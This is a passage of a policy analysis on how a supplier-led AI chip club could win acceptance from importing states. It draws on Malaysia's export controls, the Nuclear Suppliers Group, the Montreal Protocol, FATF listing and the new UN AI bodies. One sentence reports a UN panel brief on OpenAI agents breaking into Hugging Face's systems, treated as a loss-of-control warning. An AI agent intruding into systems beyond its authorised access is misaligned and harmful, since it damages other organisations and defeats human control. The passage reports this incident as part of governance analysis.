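Malaysia provides the best evidence of how an importing state behaves when its chip supply is at risk, although Washington's demands concern diversion to China, not AI safety. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the trade minister set up a task force (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips or shipping them through the country, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* found a large gap in this rule. The permit requirement depends on a possible link to weapons of mass destruction, so it might not stop a sale to an ordinary Chinese technology company.

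Washington released its new licence rule on 16 November 2026. Two days later, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also sought clarification from Washington and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once he received it (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026). On 24 November, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting chips, and six related firms. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had data centres told not to host or serve the seven companies (Mustaffa, *Sudden chill amid a boom*, 2026).

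Malaysia's government had good reason to move quickly, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported bankers as saying that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. The article appeared three days before Washington released the rule, so fear of controls was already affecting investment.

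The likely damage to the whole economy was much smaller. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that the rule would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027. The economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A threat to restrict chips can evidently influence a government by endangering one important industry, even if most citizens would hardly notice the loss.

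Malaysia was more willing than able to comply with the American curbs. On 1 December, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. This was 20 months after the United States first asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment. Washington is partly at fault, since Malaysia lacked the information it needed about Nvidia's customers. A club could fix this cheaply by giving each government access to the registry entries for chips in its territory.

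Other governments have reason to watch what happens to Malaysia, because the American rule includes a mechanism for adding countries to the licence list (National Law Review).

### Why small buyers are hard to threaten

A state joins a club to get chips if the value it would lose by staying out exceeds the cost of following the rules. For a small buyer, that value may be tiny, while part of the cost stays the same however few chips it buys.

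Suppose a low-income state wants 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Owning them would be worth $10 million a year to the state, net of their price, but it could get 80 percent of that value from rented servers and published models. Exclusion from the club would therefore cost it $2 million a year. If membership requires a competent AI regulator that costs $3 million a year, the state does better without the chips. Perfect inspections would not change this, because the club can take away only $2 million a year. The regulator would cost $3,000 a year per chip, while the same regulator would cost $30 per chip in a country with 100,000 chips.

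The state might still sign, because passing a law takes little effort if nobody enforces it. The immediate danger would be small, since 1,000 H100s would need about 19 months to do the calculations used to train GPT-4. A club could sensibly exempt such buyers, as the Diffusion Framework did for small orders. But it could not then threaten to withhold chips from a state that let smugglers operate through its ports.

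Low-income states may also need other things more than chips. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that people in many places need infrastructure investment, finance and technical support before they can benefit from advanced AI. A ministry without reliable electricity or trained staff would gain little from a right to buy chips.

### What a club could offer

Before O'Keefe, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already proposed sharing AI's benefits with states that regulate it. The paper suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. Countries might earn membership by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use.

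*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares such bargains with the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be read as a deal to pay countries for their genetic resources. Many importing states would have less bargaining power than a country with rare plants that foreign companies want, because they may have only their own good conduct to offer. States with spare electricity or useful minerals can ask for more.

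| Benefit | Cost to the club | What a defector keeps | Has a government offered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip quota | Little, unless chips are scarce | Every chip delivered | The United States, in quotas that never took effect |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Computing time and some risk of misuse | Its answers and anything built with them | Not in return for AI safety laws, as far as public records show |
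| A copy of the model | Loss of control over it | The model, permanently | The same |
| Shared computing centre | Construction, chips and power | Results only, if the centre is abroad | For some regions and countries, without a club's conditions |
| Training | Teachers and scholarships | The skills | China, and the United States through Pax Silica |
| Money | Taxpayers' funds | Whatever it has received | Investment through Pax Silica, but not for AI safety laws |

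**Chip quotas** may earn suppliers money, since the recipients pay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that leading AI states might share benefits partly to increase their market share. Suppliers can limit their losses by delivering in instalments. If a state is due 60,000 chips over three years, six deliveries of 10,000 would let the club stop after the first sign of bad faith. However, an honest buyer would have to wait much longer to fill its data centre.

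**Model access** can take two forms in Belfield's plan for a jointly trained model. Users could send requests directly to the model's operator, or a licensed company in a member state could receive the model and run it for local users. With direct access, a state that defected would lose the service but might already have used the model's answers to train a cheaper model. A licensed company could adapt the model to local needs, but the member state's government could seize the weights.

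**Shared computing centres** already exist, such as the European Union's EuroHPC and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that such centres explicitly serve developing countries, with published eligibility criteria and independent review. It also recommends that users be able to move their work to other computers. That would protect a hospital if the centre cut it off, but it would also weaken the club's threat to cut off defectors. A defecting state would be left with no chips if the centre were in a supplier state, but could keep the centre's chips if they were on its own soil.

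**Training** is cheap but impossible to take back. It is still a good investment for a club, because regulators who can interpret safety tests help their country comply. If the country later leaves, it keeps some knowledge of how the club's inspectors work, but the club loses little else.

Money matters most to states that have little to fear from losing chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. A club could pay its own contribution in instalments after each successful inspection, so that a state that defected would keep only the payments it had already earned. But a poor state needs money to hire a regulator before those payments arrive, so the club would have to advance some of the money and accept the risk of losing it.

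The Philippines shows what a government can get without promising any AI safety rules. When the Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026, the United States announced plans for an economic zone there of about 16 square kilometres. A Philippine Senate hearing heard forecasts of some 200,000 jobs, $70 billion of investment over ten years and the transfer of chip-making technology, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. These forecasts may prove far too high, but Manila would still compare them with what it got from a club that offered scholarships in return for inspections.

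### Who gets to write the rules

The Cairo Review sets out three reasons why unilateral chip controls may be unjust, and all three could also apply to a club:

- **Fair trade.** Trade should offer every participant a fair gain. The philosopher Aaron James argues that strict patent rules can be fair among rich countries but unfair to poor ones. A uniform safety standard could have the same effect, because a state with few chips pays far more per chip to meet it.
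- **Coercion.** Laura Valentini, another philosopher, argues that an economic system that restricts people's freedom must be justifiable to them. Importing states could say that nobody asked them before the suppliers made chips conditional.
- **Interdependence.** The political theorist Charles Beitz holds that countries which depend on one another owe one another justice. If AI becomes as necessary as energy, its makers may have a duty to share access to it.

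The divide between states that may build frontier AI and states that may only use it could also become permanent. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) argues that only the United States and China can come close to controlling every stage of AI production, which leaves all other countries dependent on one or both. The divide would exist without a club, but a strict limit on new training runs could make it much harder to overcome if American companies kept the models they had already trained.

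A club can answer part of the objection by admitting any state that meets published criteria. This would prevent suppliers from inventing a new reason to refuse a country they disliked. It would not help a country too poor to meet the criteria, so open membership is fair only if the club also helps pay for compliance or sets lower requirements for small buyers.

Importing states could also have seats in the body that writes the rules. International AI negotiations have a poor record of including them. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, but none was in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

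A seat would give importers little influence if suppliers could always outvote them. A club of five suppliers and 40 importing states could require that a majority of each group approve any standard. Suppliers then could not impose a rule alone, and importing states could not use their greater numbers to abolish safety testing. Suppliers would probably resist, since they control the chips and can already set their own conditions.

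Another reply is that everybody is exposed to an AI catastrophe. The Cairo Review objects to weighing justice against the security of powerful states, because claims of justice may not be interests to trade off like any other, but preventing a catastrophe that crosses borders serves importing states too. It justifies strict rules for the companies most likely to cause one, many of which are in the United States, but not suppliers regulating their customers before themselves.

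### Dependence and the threat of a cutoff

Just Security defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another country. The club could give its members a means of coercion in disputes unrelated to AI safety. Once an importing state's hospitals, courts and tax offices run on imported AI, a supplier could threaten to cut them off in a dispute over fishing rights or a United Nations vote.

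In June 2026, an American order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, which made this fear more concrete. García-Herrero and Dutta report that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice. The company switched off both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc (*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Washington justified the order on safety grounds, saying it had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic described this workaround as minor. A club that cut off a country for safety reasons might therefore look just as coercive, unless the country could see the evidence and challenge it. Published grounds for suspension, a notice period and a right of appeal would help, with an exception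 for emergencies.

García-Herrero and Dutta would have dependent states pool enough compute to keep essential services running during a cutoff. They do not claim that this would end dependence, only that it would give those states time to negotiate. A reserve raises *s*, so it seems to work against the club. It can also make joining less dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| | Without a reserve | With a reserve |
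|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from joining, before costs | 7 | 6 |
| Cost of the rules | 3 | 3 |
| Damage from a sudden cutoff | 20 | 8 |
| Expected yearly damage, at a one-in-four chance | 5 | 2 |
| Net result of joining | −1 | +1 |

The state joins only if it has the reserve. So a club that wants its members' trust might do better to help them build one, even though each member would then lose less from being expelled.

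A 2026 Just Security article proposes agreements that guarantee supply, modelled on the International Energy Agency, whose members hold emergency oil stocks. Stored chips age much faster than stored oil, but a country needs only enough of them to keep its existing services running, not to match the newest models. States had made no such agreements when the article was published.

### How swing states and middle powers behave

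States caught between the United States and China have reason to avoid choosing one permanently. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have both technical ability and room to manoeuvre. She identifies three strategies: delaying commitments, siding with one power on selected issues, and helping rival systems agree on norms. States delay because they do not know which technology or rules will prevail, and an early choice could be hard to reverse.

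Singapore's recent conduct fits the idea of selective alignment. It has joined Pax Silica and is working with Washington against chip smuggling, but this does not show that it would accept a club's AI laws. South Korea is an awkward example of an importing state because its memory companies also make it a supplier, so it would help set the club's condition as well as have to meet it.

Tran argues that importing states could gain influence by certifying AI systems when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims. A club could use Singaporean or Indian experts to inspect both American and Chinese data centres. This would give importing states a useful role in the regime, though their governments might be reluctant to report a violation by a major trading partner.

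Britain responded to the June order by looking for leverage of its own. A government minister told the House of Lords that Britain wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that French and German intelligence agencies have turned to European AI companies. If such efforts succeed, some of today's importing states will control chokepoints themselves, and a club will need the consent of more governments.

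Middle powers have written many AI rules, but few are legally binding. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and serious incidents in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of these subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

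A club's standard would therefore require new law almost everywhere. The lack of binding rules doesn't prove that these governments oppose them, since most of the developers they would want to regulate are abroad. Among the countries in the study, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, though few people would expect either to buy many advanced chips. They evidently want influence over foreign developers even without a promise of chips. A club could offer them that influence through a vote on the rules for American companies, if Washington agreed.

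## Earlier supplier clubs attached to wider treaties

Most countries have at some point accepted rules that a small group of states wrote without them. Nuclear exporters wrote such rules in the 1970s, the founders of the ozone treaty in the 1980s, and the main financial powers from 1989. Unlike CoCom or the Wassenaar Arrangement, all three regimes linked a small enforcing group or a trade penalty to a body that covers nearly the whole world, as a hybrid chip regime would.

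### Nuclear suppliers and the exception for India

Equipment and fuel for a nuclear power station can also help a country make a bomb. Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) therefore lets members supply them only if the nuclear material involved is open to inspection. The article covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use but does not list it, so an exporter that read those words strictly could lose orders to one that read them loosely. In 1971 a group of suppliers began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a common reading. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published a "trigger list" in 1974 of items whose export triggers the inspection requirement.

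In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT. France, a major exporter, had not joined either, and so stayed out of the Zangger Committee. In 1975, seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, started separate talks in London, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Members adopt its guidelines by consensus, not by treaty, and apply them through their own export licences.

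In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the NSG went well beyond Article III.2. It required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear material, not just what they were buying. The suppliers thus added a control list and a stricter condition of sale to the general duty and inspectors that the near-universal treaty provided.

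Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to export rules, since alliances, cost and the treaty's other provisions also discouraged governments from building a bomb. Export rules did not stop Pakistan, which built its centrifuges partly from components sold by European companies. Many of the components were too ordinary to be on the trigger list.

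The suppliers also waived for India their own condition that buyers accept full-scope safeguards. India could not meet it because it keeps its military facilities closed to inspectors. On 6 September 2008, the NSG adopted a special policy for India by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. The group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) exempted sales to India's inspected civilian programme from the condition. In return, India committed to follow the group's export guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing.

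Nuke Info Tokyo's *Japanese Groups Protest NSG Exemption for India* describes full-scope safeguards as a requirement of the NPT, and WILPF (2008), a women's peace organisation, said that the waiver broke the treaty's rules. That is doubtful, because the suppliers waived a condition of their own that went further than Article III.2. Still, the waiver let India, which had developed nuclear weapons outside the treaty, buy what other non-members could not.

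WILPF also accused the United States of putting heavy pressure on six governments that had openly opposed the deal. Any one of the 45 members could have blocked it under the consensus rule, but none did. Requiring unanimity to waive a chip club's safety condition would therefore give less protection than one might expect.

The exception applied only to India and set no criteria that other countries could meet. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it, but China sold it more reactors, arguing that an agreement from before China joined the NSG covered them. A waiver can also be difficult to narrow later. When the group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT in 2011, The Hindu reports, India's foreign minister told parliament that India's partners must "fully honour" their 2008 promises.

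The waiver was defensible because India was already a nuclear power and the deal brought more of its civilian reactors under inspection. A chip club could make the same argument for a valuable partner that regulated most of its AI developers but exempted a military laboratory. Smaller importing states would then have good reason to ask why they had to meet the full standard.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

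Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were commonly used in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics. They damage the ozone layer wherever they escape, so a ban in some countries would achieve little if production moved elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals and imposed trade penalties on countries that did not join.

UNEP's *Article 4* gives the amended rule, which required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to bar products containing CFCs, on a list to be agreed, and discourage sales of technology for making CFCs. The original wording, also published by UNEP, barred only developing countries from exporting to non-members. Richer members could still export, but from 1993 those exports counted as their own consumption. A country that made 100 tons and sold 20 to a non-member would have had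 to report consumption of 100 tons, not 80.

The treaty did not need a separate core, because every member enforced the trade rule. Each new member also left outsiders with one fewer supplier. A chip club would not need to add suppliers over time if all the important ones were founding members.

Two clauses of Article 4 would be useful for chips:

- Members may trade normally with a state that has not joined if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies and it has submitted the data to show this. The list of related decisions in UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* includes one that applied this clause to Colombia.
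- A country counts as a non-member for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. It can therefore be an insider for the original CFCs and an outsider for chemicals added later.

The first clause is a better model than the India waiver, because any country can qualify and has to prove its case. A chip club could use a similar clause for Taiwan, which cannot join most treaties but has followed the ozone limits voluntarily. The second clause would let a chip club introduce stricter rules for the newest chips without expelling countries that had accepted only the older rules.

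In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. Richer members have since put more than $4 billion into it. Developing countries with low consumption also got ten more years to meet the limits. By 2009, every UN member state had ratified the protocol. Members have cut their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99 percent. In 2022, the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

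Economists disagree about how much of this success the trade ban explains. Barrett, whose test for stable treaties Nordhaus built on, credits the ban with much of the treaty's wide membership. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFCs were roughly what countries would have made voluntarily. Both claims can be partly right, because the ban could have drawn countries into the treaty without causing the first members' early cuts.

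The dates suggest, without proving, that money mattered more than the trade rule. China and India stayed out in 1987, when the trade rule was already in the text, and joined in 1991 and 1992, after the other members had agreed to create the fund. But both also joined shortly before the export ban took effect in 1993. Substitutes for CFCs were becoming available in the same years, which made joining easier as the disadvantages of staying out grew.

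Members never used one part of the penalty. Article 4 required them to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in the chemicals, and in 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' ban on importing products made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

The treaty's most serious known breach happened in a member country. Countries reported that they had almost stopped making CFC-11 by about 2006, so emissions should have been falling slowly as the remaining gas leaked from old foam and equipment. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had instead been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. China had been a member for more than two decades, so the treaty's trade rule against non-members did not apply.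 Air samples revealed the violation, which no government had reported.

### Finance and the power of a public list

Money launderers can move their funds to whichever country has the weakest rules. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. FATF tells governments, through 40 recommendations rather than a treaty, to take measures such as making banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

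FATF reaches the rest of the world through nine regional bodies, which assess their own members using FATF's method. It had 39 members, which accounted for about 85 percent of the world's economic output, but more than 200 jurisdictions had committed to its standards (FATF 2022). Most of those jurisdictions have no seat in the group that writes the rules. In June 2026, FATF launched a Global Strategy Group that includes the heads of the regional bodies, but only as advisers (FATF 2026).

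FATF publishes a grey list and a black list. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them by set dates. When they finish, inspectors visit and FATF removes them from the list. In June 2026, Algeria and Namibia left the grey list, while Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined it. The black list had only three countries in October: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

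The grey list does not ban anything. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' binding duties come from American law, and that a listing does not require extra checks on every customer from the listed country. Banks may still avoid some of those customers, because checks cost money and a mistake could cost much more.

Lagarda and Verastegui estimated the damage by comparing each listed country's financial flows with the flows expected from its economy and world conditions, and separately by looking for a sudden change on the date of publication. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly output, or $650 million to $1.3 billion for a country that produces $50 billion a quarter. Only 40 to 70 percent of the loss came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships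 they have ended.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in inflows. Other evidence is less clear. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a study of 38 tax havens that found little effect, and a study of payment messages that found listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. They also note that results for the black list depend on which countries a study includes and how it defines a listing. Listing probably does carry a financial penalty on average, but the size of that penalty is uncertain.

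Governments respond to being listed anyway. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. A government that fears the list may pass a law whether or not investors would have left.

Passing laws has turned out to be much easier than making them work. The 76 percent compliance rate that Trager and colleagues cite covers only laws and regulations. FATF's own results for enforcement were poor:

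| What FATF assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Laws on who really owns a company | Adequate in 52% of jurisdictions |
| Enforcement of those laws | Substantially effective in 9% |
| Supervision of banks and other businesses | Effective in 10% |
| Prevention of money laundering by private companies | Low or moderate effectiveness in 97% |

FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach. More than 80 percent of FATF members understood their risks well and responded to them, but outside this core, only 19 percent of countries that belonged solely to a regional body did. In October 2026, FATF's president said that 84 percent of the results assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF then agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity,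 according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

A chip club could copy the list before it was ready to deny anyone chips. Malaysia's stalled data-centre financing suggests that investors would pay attention to it. Chip sellers might respond less than banks do, because Nvidia would be giving up a large order, whereas a bank loses little by dropping a few small foreign clients. The club would therefore still need licence rules for buyers that sellers were willing to supply.

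### Four conditions for wide acceptance

These three cases suggest four conditions that help a small group win wide acceptance. None met all four equally well, though the ozone treaty came closest.

| Condition | Nuclear supply | Ozone | Finance | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap substitute for the dangerous activity | Partly, since power stations do not need weapons-grade material | Yes, within a few years | Not applicable, since lawful banking can continue | For most users, but not for new frontier developers |
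| Clear measure of compliance | For declared material | Yes | For laws, much less for results | For declared chips, much less for safety |
| Money for those who bear the cost | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | A dedicated fund | Mainly training and advice | Only proposals |

A CFC is the same molecule every year, so negotiators could name it in a treaty without the entry going out of date. In AI, by contrast, the compute needed for a given capability has been halving in months. FATF's standards are widely accepted even though it has had to extend them to cryptocurrencies, so a changing field does not rule out wide acceptance, but FATF's recommendations are easier to change than a treaty.

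The ozone treaty combines binding rules with fast revision. Members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying each change. If they cannot reach consensus, they need two thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. A chip club could revise its compute threshold in the same way, with separate majorities of suppliers and importing states. Suppliers could still lose patience if a dangerous new method appeared between meetings.

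Cheap substitutes for CFCs let countries keep their refrigerators. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be access to tested models, which would let a country have the benefits without training a frontier model itself. That would satisfy many hospitals and ministries, but not a government that wanted its own frontier developer for security or prestige.

Whether a country needs a substitute for frontier training depends on whether the club demands testing or a halt. Belfield expects the cost of complying with his rules to be a small fraction of what a frontier developer already spends. If he is right, a country does not need a substitute, because it can continue training under supervision. A limit such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid frontier training, and no other activity would give a new developer the same result.

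**A clear measure of compliance.** Governments report their CFC consumption in tons, and scientists can check the total by measuring CFCs in the air. Inspectors can count declared chips about as easily as governments count tons, but they have no equivalent of air sampling to reveal an undeclared training run. Frontier runs are few, though, and Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, each of which conducts only one or two a year.

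FATF's record shows the risk of judging countries by their laws because laws are the easiest thing to measure. If a chip club gave full access in return for good legislation, many countries would probably pass it, whether or not they enforced it. The club could instead grant a small quota when a country passed the law, and a larger one after reviewers had traced several real training runs through the regulator's files. In a country with no frontier developers, the regulator would have no such files, so the club would have to test it on chip sales and large cloud contracts.

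The easiest condition for a chip club to meet would be providing money for those who bear the cost. The ozone fund had to help factories replace equipment, while most importing states would mainly need a competent regulator. At the $3 million a year assumed earlier for a low-income state, a fund could pay for regulators in 100 such states for $300 million a year, about what 10,000 H100s cost in 2025. That amount would not compensate a country for giving up a frontier AI industry, which could cost far more.

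Even a club that did well on all four would start in a different political climate. *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals based on organisations from decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. FATF's combination of voluntary standards, regional assessors and national enforcement would therefore be easier to copy than the NPT, but also more likely to produce laws that governments do not enforce.

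## Connecting the core to United Nations bodies

The nuclear suppliers could point to a treaty that nearly every state had joined and to inspectors from an agency tied to the United Nations. A chip club would have much less to build on, because the UN created its scientific panel and yearly forum on AI only in 2025, and neither can bind a government. A club could still connect itself to them, or to stronger bodies that grow out of them, and the type of connection would determine how much control the suppliers kept.

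### Regime complexes and nesting

Raustiala and Victor developed the idea of a regime complex in 2004 to explain changes in the rules on plant genes. Governments had long treated seeds and wild plants as free for anyone to take. By the 1990s, the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's rights over the genetic resources on its territory, while World Trade Organization (WTO) rules required members to protect the rights of people who bred new plant varieties. Neither agreement outranked the other. Governments therefore went forum shopping, choosing whichever institution suited them, and sometimes deliberately wrote rules in one that conflicted with rules in another.

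Robert Keohane and David Victor applied the idea of a regime complex to climate policy in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They placed regime complexes in the middle of a scale that runs from a single integrated set of rules to complete fragmentation. They argued that a loose complex is easier to adapt and so could achieve more than a comprehensive treaty that states would not accept.

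Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, draw on this work to argue against a powerful new AI agency. They call the present AI complex weak because its institutions mostly work separately. In a strong one, the institutions would align their targets, share information and settle their conflicts. Klein and Patrick, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, are more worried about fragmentation and cite cyberspace as a warning. They predicted in 2024 that a scientific body would come first, common standards later, and agreement on collective security last. So far, the UN has created a scientific body but no safety agency.

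A small institution is nested in a wider one if it acts within aims or rules the wider one sets. Free-trade areas are an example, because WTO rules allow them only on certain conditions. Roberts and colleagues describe a looser case, in which the G20 delegated parts of international tax policy to the OECD, a smaller and less representative body with more expertise.

Parallel institutions, such as Pax Silica and the UN forum, work on the same subject without being tied to each other. Rival institutions try to take over each other's members or tasks. The World AI Cooperation Organization, for example, would become a rival to a chip club if it issued its own safety certificates and told members to ignore the club's.

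### The UN bodies in December 2026

In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Panel reviews existing research and writes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when it considers them necessary. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe what AI models do but can't tell governments which ones to restrict.

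In its preliminary report in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that evidence on AI may become clear only when it is too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel's first brief, published in September and summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The Panel concluded that stopping that incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

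The Dialogue is a forum for discussion that meets for at most two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, not a negotiated agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

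- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity
- The need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular
- The need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

None of the four mentions compute thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities or export controls. This is unsurprising, since governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written submissions before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first, as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports.

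Geneva also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives through common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but acknowledges that such a dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. It would be most useful to countries outside their rivalry.

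Neither body can license companies, inspect data centres or penalise a state, and the resolution limits both to non-military AI. Their future is also uncertain because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue them in the session that opens in September 2027. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before that session. The United Nations expects the Panel's next annual report to inform the Dialogue.

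The United States, the most important supplier state, has doubts about the whole arrangement. According to the Inquirer, a US representative said that the country would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the Panel's selection had not been transparent. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the members had been chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

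At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December.

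Two leaders at the same summit called for conditions on trade in AI. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted any sale of AI to include the buyer's right to cut off the system in an emergency. Both conditions would bind the companies that sell AI, unlike a chip club's conditions, which bind the countries that buy chips.

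### Four possible links

A club could use UN bodies for evidence, review, certification or enforcement.

| Link | What governments must agree on | Who can block it | What the club gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel supplies evidence for thresholds | How to turn the Panel's findings into a number | Suppliers that reject the method, or a General Assembly that ends the Panel | Some freedom to choose a convenient number |
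| The Dialogue reviews the club's rules | What suppliers report, and how often | Suppliers that refuse to report, or any state if the review needs consensus | Secrecy about refusals |
| A UN-linked agency certifies states | A standard, inspections, a budget and the legal weight of a certificate | Suppliers that ignore certificates, or states that refuse inspectors | The decision on who meets the standard |
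| The Security Council deals with serious breaches | That the breach threatens international peace | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | Control over the timing and outcome of those cases |

**Evidence** is the easiest to arrange, since the club needs nobody's permission to use a published report. But the Panel cannot recommend a threshold, so the club has to derive one. It could, for instance, take the smallest amount of compute that the Panel says has produced a model with some dangerous capability, and set the threshold at a tenth of that. If the Panel reports 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, this margin would last a little over two years, longer than the wait for the next annual report.

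Such a formula would make it harder for suppliers to pick a number that covered foreign developers and exempted their own. It would work badly if developers kept their test results secret, because the Panel reviews research and does not run tests. The club could require its members' companies to give the Panel those results.

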